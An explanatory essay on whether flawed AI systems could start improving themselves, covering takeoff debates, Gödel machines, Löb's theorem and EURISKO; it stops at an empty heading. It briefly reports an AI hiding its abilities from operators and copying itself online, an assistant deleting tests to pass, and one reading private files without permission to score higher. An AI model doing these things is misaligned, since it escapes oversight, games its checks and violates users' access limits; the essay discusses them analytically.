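# Whether Crude AI Systems Could Start Improving Themselves Before Self-Modification Is Reliable

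## The argument that a crude system is enough to begin

A self-improving AI system is one that changes itself and works better afterwards. Early writing on the subject mostly pictured a very capable machine that understood its own design well. A cruder system, one that only partly works and is often wrong, might still find a few useful changes to itself, keep the ones that help, and become slightly better at finding more. The question is whether this process can start before anyone knows how to make self-modification reliable. Self-modification is reliable when people have strong assurance, from a proof or its equivalent, that the new version is better than the old one and keeps the same goals.

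Suppose a mediocre coding assistant, a program that writes and repairs software on request, has a fault that makes its file search skip every file whose name contains a space. Its developers give it its own source code and ask for twenty repairs. Fifteen break something, and the developers' automatic tests catch all of them. Of the other five, four make no difference and one fixes the file search. No one had to trust the assistant, and it didn't need a deep understanding of how it works. It can now read files that it used to miss, and one of those may contain the next fault.

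### The loop and what it can change

The assistant and its tests form a self-improvement loop, in which a system repeatedly proposes changes to itself and each change is kept or discarded after it is tested. The part that proposes changes is called the proposer, and whatever judges them is called the evaluator. The evaluator may be a test suite, a mathematical proof, the rules of a game, another model's opinion or a person. The hit rate is the share of proposed changes that are real improvements, which is one in twenty in the example.

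Evaluators fail in two ways that matter here. In a false acceptance, the loop keeps a harmful change because the evaluator missed the harm. For example, a change might make file search faster but garble a type of file that no test covers. Gaming the evaluator means raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure, as when an assistant "repairs" a failing program by deleting the test.

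Four things can change in such a loop. The least of them is an answer, which the system drafts, criticises and rewrites without changing how it will approach the next problem. A change to the scaffold lasts longer. The scaffold is the ordinary program around a language model that prompts it, gives it tools and handles its output, and the faulty file search is part of it. People can read a scaffold line by line and restore yesterday's version in seconds. The third is the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. New weights can alter everything a system does, and nobody can tell what they will do by reading them. The fourth is the procedure that makes the changes: the rules for generating proposals, the method for choosing among them, and the recipe for training.

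Self-improvement is recursive when the changes also make the system better at improving itself. Changing its improvement procedure does this directly, but other changes can too. For example, a better file search also helps the assistant look for its own faults. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, used a stricter definition. He distinguished recursive improvers, which could replace their whole algorithm with a better one several times, from programs that tune themselves within a fixed algorithm and programs that merely rewrite themselves, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. He knew of no working example of the recursive kind at the time.

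### From Good and Minsky to the "seed AI"

In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) argued that once a machine is "good enough", people can set it to designing an even better one, and an "explosion" follows. The passage does not specify how good the machine must be. In the better-known version of 1965, Good started from an "ultraintelligent machine", defined as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine would outdo its designers at that too. The inference is hard to fault, but it depends on a very high starting point and has no bearing on what a crude system could do.

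A year later, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, required less. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints his claim that, to improve itself substantially, a program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding" of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. Such a program would have to propose changes and evaluate them, but Minsky did not require it to do either well. He judged that the programs of 1966 still fell short because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. John von Neumann, whose work on self-reproducing machines also appeared in 1966, expected a threshold too. Yampolskiy quotes his view that below a critical size, machines that build other machines produce ever poorer ones, while above it the process can become explosive.

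Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), turned the idea into a proposal to build a "seed AI", an initial system designed to improve itself. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, reconstructs the reasoning. In 2003, they write, deep learning did not work and nothing else worked well either, so it was reasonable to think that progress would require understanding intelligence. On this view, anyone who had that understanding could write a small, clean program and let it take over the hard part. A reader commented beneath the essay that the Singularity Institute had actually intended to build such a system.

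A seed AI would have been weak at first but not crude, because its makers would have understood why it worked. The flawed coding assistant was not built with that understanding, so whether it can start improving itself too needs a separate argument.

### Four premises and their critics

Starting a loop with a weak system, so that early gains help to produce later ones, is called bootstrapping. The case that it can work rests on four premises:

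1. A weak system sometimes suggests a useful change to itself.
2. Checking a change is often easier than inventing it.
3. People, or the system, can undo a bad change.
4. The gains that a loop keeps raise the chance of further gains.

Nothing in the list requires a high success rate. A system whose proposed changes are wrong nineteen times in twenty is good enough, provided that testing takes few resources and few bad changes pass.

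The oldest objection is that weak systems are not capable enough to improve themselves. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that many AI researchers called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Their view drew on decades of learning programs that had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall observed that chimpanzees learn but will never create even a chimp-level AI. He did not accept that unlimited improvement is impossible, since the scientific community seems to manage it, but he thought it would require a whole community of machines, each at the level of a research scientist. Yampolskiy guessed that the minimum level needed would be about human, though he did not rule out a lower one. He also warned that a system may be too complex to understand itself, much as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain.

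These objections are about unlimited improvement or complete self-understanding, and fixing a file search requires neither. Hall did make one forecast that bears directly on weak systems, which was that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs in which language models were useful.

Yampolskiy also offered a short but flawed proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. He considered a program that cannot solve some problem, then modifies itself and solves it. He argued that the modification was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, a contradiction. The same reasoning would imply that nobody ever learns to read, because anyone who can learn to read could read already. The proof also omits the evaluator, which adds information to the loop that the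 proposer did not have.

Doubts about checking are more serious. Yampolskiy argues that no change is purely an improvement, because a gain in one area comes with a loss in another. If one version of a program plays better chess and the other plays better poker, neither is clearly better. A system that aims at greater general intelligence would also have to test for intelligence above its own level, and nobody knows how to do that. Yampolskiy also cites the researcher Hugo de Garis's point that no higher part of the system exists to judge changes to the top-level structures that steer the whole process. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "often" in the second premise. It is easy to check whether a file search finds all the files but hard to check whether a new training recipe has produced a wiser system, so the premise weakens as the thing being improved becomes more general.

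Undoing a bad change requires an intact copy of the old version and a person or system that notices the harm. Software is easy to copy, so noticing the harm is the harder part. Bugs that do not hurt performance are hard to detect, and Yampolskiy feared that they would accumulate over generations, like mutations, until the system broke down or began to misjudge its own successors. Misjudgment is the worse outcome because a damaged evaluator can approve more harmful changes. An evaluator that the self-improvement loop cannot modify prevents this, but hidden bugs could still accumulate. Another option is to accept only changes proven to be improvements, as the Gödel machine does.

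Yudkowsky has a different reason to doubt that people could always restore an earlier version. In a scenario he sketched in an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), an AI that has rebuilt itself several times decides to hide its abilities from its operators and sets up a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Restoring an earlier version would then achieve little. A crude system could not hide and copy itself in this way, so the scenario matters only if a loop that starts crude becomes more sophisticated.

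That depends on the fourth premise, which attracts the most varied opposition. Some critics expect the easy improvements to run out. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20%, the second by 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Others doubt that the gains will be in the abilities needed for further improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy cites, showed that a machine able to build a slightly more capable machine leads after enough generations to superintelligence, but only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. Chalmers acknowledged that this assumption could fail because the abilities people care to amplify may have little to do with skill at designing software. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*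 describes the bottlenecks on progress as structural and external to the machine, so that they remain when model development speeds up.

Hall pointed to evolution, a blind search that builds on its own results. By the logic of the bootstrap fallacy, it should have stalled at single-celled life, but it did not. Something kept the search manageable as organisms grew more complex, and if people found out what it was, they could perhaps use it in software. This is an argument from analogy and does not explain how to build such a system, but it counts against the idea that every crude search must stall early.

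### Christiano and Yudkowsky on precursors

The best-known dispute about crude self-improvement is over how much it would achieve. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is generally easier to work out than the thing itself, so the worse version tends to come first. He applies this to AI as a whole and to self-improvement, concluding that "AI that is mediocre at self-improvement" will exist before any AI that is great at it. Similarly, AI that speeds up AI development slightly will come before AI that speeds it up significantly, which will come before AI that speeds it up radically. Christiano also addresses the counter-argument that some systems "fizzle out" after a few improvements while others keep going. He treats it as a version of the idea that AI needs a single missing ingredient before it becomes general,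 which he thinks is unlikely.

Christiano's mediocre improver could work alongside people. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he considered Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, a great advance as a demonstration but still not useful. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and a large effect on the speed of coding well before anything dramatic happened. He expected AI to eventually double the pace of AI research as a whole, even after accounting for human bottlenecks. The next doubling might then take six months, and the one after that three. In this picture, people do nearly all the work when the self-improvement loop begins, and their share shrinks over time.

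Yudkowsky accepted that precursors would exist but denied that they would have to matter. He granted that an almost critical nuclear pile existed in the squash court at the University of Chicago about an hour before the first critical one. The Wright brothers also had prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower. People looking back can always find a forerunner with 95% of the technology, but that doesn't mean it had 95% of the effect, or even 10%.

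Yudkowsky replied to the sentence about mediocre self-improvement that there is a huge gap between what a nuclear pile does at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and what it does at 1.001. In a pile, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. If two piles start with a million neutrons each, then after 10,000 generations the pile at 0.999 has about 45 left, while the pile at 1.001 has about 22 billion. The corresponding number in a self-improvement loop is the gain ratio, the size of one cycle's improvement divided by the size of the previous cycle's. A very small rise in this ratio could make the difference between a loop whose improvements die away and one whose improvements keep growing.

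In the second half of the reply, Yudkowsky argued that Christiano was tacitly taking "before" to mean five years before, when it might mean five days. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to put together AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution. The equivalent period for AI might be a month, or possibly an hour.

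Christiano expected a self-improving system to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they are, with its ability doubling about once a year. He questioned why this would happen only once its ability doubled every ten seconds. He thought a sudden jump was possible if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day began to. The delayed gains would then arrive all at once.

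In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post summarising the exchange, Scott Alexander (2022) was not persuaded by the nuclear pile analogy. Improvements, unlike neutrons, do not disappear, so he argued that any AI that can consistently improve its intelligence is "critical" in some sense. He imagined a man with an immortal, editable brain who needs a year to raise his own IQ by one point. The second point may take longer, because the easiest discovery is gone, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer. Human scientists keep making discoveries without getting any cleverer, so an AI might also keep improving at a steady pace even if its gains do not feed on each other. Alexander also thought that Yudkowsky's position requires a strange pattern, in which AI helps research a little, then offers nothing more across a wide gap, and then becomes superintelligent. In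 some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need the professor for some problems, which suggests that research ability comes in degrees.

Alexander makes a good point that a weak self-improvement loop need not die out as a subcritical reaction does, which limits what the comparison with a nuclear pile can show. The comparison still holds for acceleration, which was Yudkowsky's concern, because a loop that adds one improvement a year may look the same for a while as one in which each improvement speeds up the next. The two sides are close on whether a crude system can start improving itself. Christiano expects that it can, and Yudkowsky thinks it probably can but takes little comfort from that.

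Soares and Bensinger wrote in 2022 that the big update of the preceding decade was that people might "fumble their way" to artificial general intelligence that can do extraordinary things before it does much self-improvement. If the first such mind is complex and badly organised, it may master other sciences before it can understand itself. Soares still saw a decent chance that people would have the first general reasoners work on their own design and get a large boost, and he expected a self-improving system to be even harder to understand and to align (give the goals its makers intend).

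In this account, human researchers do the fumbling. Deep learning's progress supports the idea that crude methods can go a long way without understanding, but it also makes an early self-improvement loop less necessary, because those researchers can supply the improvements. The system that would have to bootstrap itself is also different. Yudkowsky's seed was to be small and clean, with source code it could read and rewrite. A modern language model consists mostly of weights that even its makers cannot read, and its closest equivalent to the seed's source code is the scaffold.

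## The Gödel machine: changing only what is proved better

The strictest way to run a self-improvement loop is to keep a change only when a proof shows that it is an improvement. Without proof, even a small error rate adds up over many changes. If 1% of the changes that an evaluator accepts do hidden harm, the chance that none of them did harm is about 37% after 100 accepted changes and about 0.004% after 1,000. A valid proof from true premises has no error rate, so the risk does not grow with the number of proved changes.

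For self-modification to be fully reliable, the proof must show that the new version is better, keeps the same goals, and will judge its own later changes just as strictly. A careless second version could approve a third that is worse or has different goals.

### How the machine works

The best-known design of this kind comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formulas of arithmetic can refer to themselves. It is a mathematical design for a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, and it works as follows:

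1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, which may be a poor one, and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. Its designers supply axioms. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what each action costs, what the designers assume about the environment, and the machine's complete starting software. Including the machine's own description is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself.
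3. The axioms also define the goal as a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to how well things are going. In the standard version it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its lifetime.
4. The searcher runs many small programs that write candidate rewrites and try to prove things about them. The instructions for extending a proof allow only axioms, valid inferences and direct observations of the machine's own memory, so no false step can enter.
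5. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular inequality: *expected utility if the machine switches to this rewrite now > expected utility if it keeps running its present program*.
6. When it finds one, the machine checks that there is still time to switch and hands control to the rewrite.

The searcher is the proposer and the proof is the evaluator. Only the hardware is permanently fixed. A rewrite may replace the searcher, the axioms and even the goal, but only if the machine first proves from its current axioms that the replacement serves its current goal. The same test therefore applies to changes to the testing procedure itself, which answers de Garis's worry that there is no higher level to judge the top one.

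Some of these proofs could be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine only has to show that the time saved over a long lifetime exceeds the time the switch takes, without calculating how much reward it will earn with or without the change.

Schmidhuber proved that any change made in this way is "globally optimal", because the machine compares switching now with carrying on, which includes searching for something better. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 10% faster but delete the searcher, which would otherwise have found a tenfold speed-up an hour later. If the machine runs for long enough, waiting is worth more, so the inequality is false and sound axioms cannot prove it. A rewrite that is proved better is therefore better than every alternative the searcher would have found by waiting.

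This optimality is only relative to the goal, axioms and searcher that the machine began with, and it doesn't imply that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Schmidhuber's searcher gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of the running time. He showed that this is slower than running the right program directly by at most a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If the right program is 50 instructions long and each instruction is one of two kinds, the factor is about 2^50, or a million billion.

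### Why it has not become a practical method

A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof is too long to find. Schmidhuber acknowledged this but thought it should not worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". This claim is unconvincing, because programmers improve software every day without proving that their changes help, and the mediocre coding assistant with the faulty file search needed only a set of tests.

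Most useful changes to a modern AI system can't be proved to help in advance. "Darwin Gödel Machine," which describes a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the results, gives the example of adding a new tool. The tool may help one agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained and what task the agent faces. A proof that the tool will help would require axioms describing how billions of weights respond to it and a description of the tasks the agent will meet, and nobody has either.

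The description of the world also has to be right. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent (they don't contradict each other), but consistent axioms can still be false. Suppose a delivery robot has an axiom that its battery lasts eight hours, when it really lasts six. The robot could prove that a longer route earns more reward, switch to it and run flat halfway, even though every step of the proof was valid. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues more generally that an agent which reasons by proof must first assume how probable different environments are. Its proofs about the world are therefore no more reliable than statistical estimates.

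Schmidhuber himself later co-wrote a similar critique. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) argue that the assumptions behind a proof will always be idealised, inaccurate and incomplete in an environment as complex as the real world. They also complain that researchers usually start with a finished candidate and ask whether a system could prove it safe, and so leave out the harder question of where good candidates come from.

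No one had built a Gödel machine ten years after the proposal, according to *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). At KAUST, a Saudi university, Schmidhuber has since worked on a self-rewriting system that partly implements the idea. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes the formal proofs in the original concept as nearly impossible to implement.

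Proof is more practical for more modest claims. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small programming language that can alter its own rules while it runs, but only through changes that have been proved safe for existing behavior. A person or a language model proposes a change together with a proof, and Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, accepts or rejects it. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication instruction, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result. These proofs guarantee that whatever worked before still works in the same way, but they don't show that the new feature is useful. Language models that can write proofs make the search easier, but people still have to choose what to prove and describe the world correctly.

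### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A second difficulty would remain even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power. Agents that act only on proof have trouble approving successors built on the same principles. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), written for MIRI. An agent "tiles" if it can approve such a successor, which can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor.

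The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system of the usual kind, with a definite list of axioms and enough arithmetic to express facts about its own proofs. For any statement *P*:

*If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.*

The proof uses a self-referring sentence, *L*, which is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Suppose that *T* proves *L*. Then *T* also proves that it proves *L*, and combining the two gives a proof of *P*. So if *T* proves *L*, it proves *P*, and *T* can prove this implication itself. By the theorem's assumption, *T* also proves that if it proves *P*, then *P* is true. From these two implications, *T* proves that if it proves *L*, then *P* is true. This is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L* and therefore *P*.

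If *T* could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove in particular that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, with "0 = 1" as *P*, *T* would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

Suppose a program, A, controls the gate of a dam and opens it only when it has a proof in *T* that opening it is safe. Its designers offer it a faster replacement, B, which follows the same rule. A can read B's code and prove that B will open the gate only after proving in *T* that opening it is safe. But to approve B, A must also prove that if *T* proves that opening the gate is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the gate is safe. A would therefore have to find B's safety proofs in advance, for every decision B might face.

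Working through every decision a successor would make would defeat the purpose of building it. In the 2015 MIRI report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares start from what they call the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to trust its successor on more abstract grounds. An article also called *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves but knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Löb's theorem blocks the most direct way for a proof-based agent to reach this kind of general trust.

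An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker formal system, which the agent can prove sound. But each later successor needs a still weaker system, so the line of agents gradually loses its power to reason. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless series of agents without this decline. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest repairs of this kind lead to contradictions, while weaker ones permit endless delay. For example, an agent that has to press a button at some point may prove that tomorrow's version will press it, and so not press it today. If every later version reasons the same way, none of them presses the button.

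The obstacle is less damaging to self-improvement than it first appears. *Paradoxes of rational agency* points out that such an agent cannot even prove its present reasoning sound. The agent therefore has no better guarantee if it stays the same than if it switches to a successor that reasons identically. Program A might well be able to prove that B is reliable if A is, which would probably satisfy an engineer, but A cannot switch because its rule requires an unconditional proof.

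Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the problem altogether. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, and sketch the first basic results on when these agents preserve their properties over time. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proof, but they studied proofs because they had no better formal model for reasoning about a mind without predicting its every action.

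### Small changes judged by experience

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* proposes to replace proof with experience. In its design, called "experience-based AI" or EXPAI, changes are expected to be numerous, small, reversible and tentative. The system's knowledge consists of tiny pieces called granules, each of which can make a prediction or suggest a step towards a goal. The system learns by adding and deleting granules, and never rewrites itself wholesale.

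For example, suppose a household robot notices that a door rattled just before it opened. It adds a granule that predicts that the door will open whenever it rattles. The granule starts with very low confidence, so its predictions don't affect what the robot does. If the predictions keep coming true, the granule's confidence rises and the robot may start to act on them, perhaps by moving out of the way. If they fail, the robot deletes the granule without ever having acted on it.

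The record of successful predictions takes the place of the proof in a Gödel machine. The system cannot modify the routines that break its goals into smaller ones, or the procedure that selects its actions, which does not learn. People set the overall goals and constraints, can revise them at any time, and regularly test whether the system understands and obeys them.

Steunebrink and colleagues argue that this amounts to recursive self-improvement, because better knowledge helps the system choose better actions, which give it more useful experience to learn from. They assume that the world has regularities to exploit and is not too deceptive, especially early on, when a teacher should be present. The argument is plausible but loose. It explains how such a system could keep changing itself without a proof, but not how large the gains would be or whether they would continue. The paper reports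 no experiments but cites an earlier system, AERA, as a proof of concept.

### Ability and goals without a guarantee

The Gödel machine's designer chose a rule that excludes improvements that cannot be proved. A self-improvement loop with a looser rule can keep those improvements, though it will occasionally also accept changes that are not improvements. Lack of proof therefore does not prevent a crude system from starting to improve itself, but it removes the assurance that each new version is better and has the same goals.

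That loss is more worrying for goals than for ability. Developers can measure ability by setting tasks, and a change that damages it will often lower the score, but a change in goals may leave the score the same or even raise it. Suppose a new version of the coding assistant repairs 30% more faults, partly because it has begun to open private files that it has no permission to read. A test suite that only counts repairs would accept this version. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) makes the general point that better performance does not by itself show that a system is still safe.

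Steunebrink and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of integrity. A change has "epistemological integrity" if it does not break useful knowledge and skills, and "action integrity" if the abilities it adds or alters do not lead to forbidden acts. Their granules mainly address epistemological integrity. A granule may accurately predict that nobody checks the storeroom at night, but its accuracy is no evidence that the robot will put that fact to good use.

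Goals can sometimes survive without a separate proof for each change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies idealised agents that can alter their own goals. It concludes that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current goal. For example, a cleaning robot that met both conditions would refuse to change its goal to counting to ten, because it would foresee the floor staying dirty. A robot that judged the future by whatever goal it would have then would favour the change, since counting to ten is easy. A robot that didn't foresee the effects of changing itself might make the change by accident.

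This result is about agents that have an explicit goal and always choose the best action available. A crude system has a less explicit goal and is less competent. A language model has no utility function that its developers can read off from its weights, so they cannot simply check whether it meets the condition. Preserving a goal is also not always desirable. Steunebrink and colleagues note that a proof-based system might optimise itself perfectly towards a utility function that was flawed from the start, so they want people to be able to revise the goals as they learn more.

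Without proof, developers have to rely on tests and on the ability to undo changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends testing each version on tasks not used in its development, checking that old abilities still work, isolating versions from each other and keeping earlier versions restorable. These precautions suit a weak system, whose mistakes are usually visible and limited. They become less dependable as the system improves itself, so Steunebrink and colleagues want people to test whether a growing system keeps to its constraints before it becomes too powerful or capable of deception.

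## EURISKO: a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

The idea of judging small changes by experience rather than proof is much older than EXPAI. From 1976 into the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat developed EURISKO, a program that changed its own rules, tried them out and kept those that seemed to help. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) reported what the program found and several ways it damaged itself. In *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

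### From AM to EURISKO

EURISKO grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), the subject of Lenat's doctoral thesis. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, explains that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, which often help but guarantee nothing. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to generalize a concept that had few examples. By modifying and combining concepts in this way, AM arrived at numbers, addition, multiplication and primes. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

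After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were worth having fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that the heuristics suited sets but not the number theory AM had moved on to. He wrote some new ones, and the share rose slightly. A program that could write its own heuristics would not need him to keep adding them.

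EURISKO stores each concept as a "unit", which is like a form with named slots. For example, the unit for an energy gun in a war game has slots for the kind of thing it is, how easily it hits its target, and its "Worth", a score from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics are also stored as units, and they work by examining and editing units, so they can edit other heuristics the same way they edit the units for mathematical concepts or guns.

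EURISKO repeatedly picked a topic, picked a task within it, applied the heuristics that seemed relevant, and recorded how long they took and what they produced. Units that proved useful gained Worth, and the others lost it. The heuristics therefore proposed the changes in this self-improvement loop and were also the main thing that changed. The changes were evaluated using the program's performance records, simulations of the subject it was working on, and Lenat's own judgment. At first, almost nothing was fixed, because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code.

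### Why most new rules were useless at first

Lenat had assumed that heuristics could be improved the same way AM had improved mathematical concepts. But when he applied AM's heuristics to each other, the new rules were almost always useless or worse.

The reason lay in how AM had succeeded. AM defined each concept in a few lines of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. Its definition of a set of sets, for instance, checked that something was a set and that every member was also a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", the result defined a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small, fairly blind edits often produced meaningful mathematics because useful mathematical concepts are short expressions in Lisp. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look much more like a fluke.

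Heuristics are long when written in Lisp. Each early heuristic had two main slots, one for when to apply the rule and one for what to do, and some slots held more than a page of code. Editing such a long passage nearly always broke it, just as changing a random word in a page of instructions usually produces nonsense. By contrast, changing one entry on an order form, such as the quantity, usually produces another valid order.

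Over about six years, Lenat split the code in EURISKO's rules into smaller, more specific slots. He looked for code that many rules had in common and gave it a slot of its own. For example, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing there. The average amount of code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3. Each slot now held one kind of content with a known purpose, so an edit usually produced a rule that made sense. The same editing operations began to produce a high share of valuable heuristics.

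This is encouraging for the idea that a crude system can start to improve itself, because the proposer's hit rate rose without the proposer having to become much more capable. The rate rose because the rules became easier to edit. But Lenat was mainly responsible for that change, so the most important gain came largely from outside the self-improvement loop.

EURISKO eventually made some changes of this kind itself. While it was designing computer chips, the slot for a device's parts filled up with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. The program split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat reported roughly one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics that EURISKO found. He considered new slots essential because new concepts would otherwise outgrow the existing ones and the hit rate would fall again.

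### Results in mathematics and other fields

EURISKO began its work in mathematics with about 200 concepts. In about 500 hours it considered another 1,000 and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. Of these 200, 11 were valuable new heuristics and 7 were useful new kinds of slot. That is one new heuristic for roughly every 90 concepts considered, or every 45 hours.

One of these heuristics was that if an inverse function will be used even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. EURISKO derived it from cases such as multiplication, which is quick, while the inverse, finding every way to factorise a number, is slow. Lenat noted that the program would have run better with this rule from the beginning. But he was disappointed that EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked.

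Rules that EURISKO learned could greatly affect its later searches. In a simulation of biological evolution, the program recorded which changes often occurred together in successful animals. If animals that became worse at fighting did well only when they also became better at sensing predators, a new rule would make the second change more likely whenever the first occurred. Lenat reported that evolution made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed quickly when such rules guided them, though he gave no figures.

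The chip design work shows that a search can be useful even with a low hit rate. Only about one in 500 plausible devices was interesting, and the search took about ten times as long as designing fleets for a war game, the program's best-known project. Lenat thought one in 500 was about right for a program of this kind. At one in a billion, the search would have been hopeless in the 1980s, and at one in five, nobody would have needed an AI program.

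### The Traveller tournaments

In the war game Traveller, players spent a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. Each ship had about 50 features, such as armour, engines and weapons, and many of these could take ten or more values. No computer could try every combination. Lenat entered 146 concepts that described the game and gave EURISKO a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. This was close to what the game's designers believed was the best fleet.

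EURISKO modified fleets and simulated battles between them. After each battle, it compared the winner with the loser and wrote several rules that would each have favoured the winning design. If the winner had more ships and thicker armour, for example, either could have been the reason. The program checked the candidate rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.

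After 1,300 hours of processor time and, by Johnson's account, some 10,000 battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the fleet lost 50 ships while destroying 19 of the enemy's 20, then destroyed the last with one more round of fire. The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. The idea for it came from a simulated battle in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the enemy kept missing.

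The fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules so that most of the fleet's unusual features no longer worked. EURISKO designed a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again in 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

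The second victory is good evidence that EURISKO's gains could build on each other. According to Lenat, the tournament's final rules came out only a week or so before the 1982 event, which would not have been enough time for the program to find a winning fleet the year before. EURISKO was faster in 1982 because many of its general rules of thumb about fleets still applied. One was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, the most extreme. EURISKO used it to design a ship with almost no defences that became important in the new fleet. These rules of thumb made the program better at designing Traveller fleets, but not at changing itself in general.

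Lenat described the winning ideas as loopholes. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. This was fair because the aim was to win by the published rules, but a real navy would learn nothing from it. A program that exploits a game's rules so readily might also exploit the rules for scoring its own heuristics, as EURISKO did.

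### Lenat's part in the results

EURISKO ran overnight, and Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of machine time. He deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate, he would have judged its results about a hundred times in 1,300 hours. He credited about 60% of the tournament win to himself and 40% to the program, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

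By Lenat's account, EURISKO produced all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the rest himself and caught occasional errors in the new rules that would have taken the program a very long time to correct. The result is therefore stronger evidence for a crude proposer working with a skilled evaluator than for a loop that runs by itself. The tournament was at least an independent test, since no heuristic could alter its outcome by editing EURISKO's records.

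The split applies only to Traveller, but people also helped with the mathematics work. Lenat and two colleagues first condensed most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50 more general ones. Lenat later tidied up EURISKO's number theory by hand, for example by replacing a valid but slow method of factorising numbers with a fast one.

### One change to a heuristic

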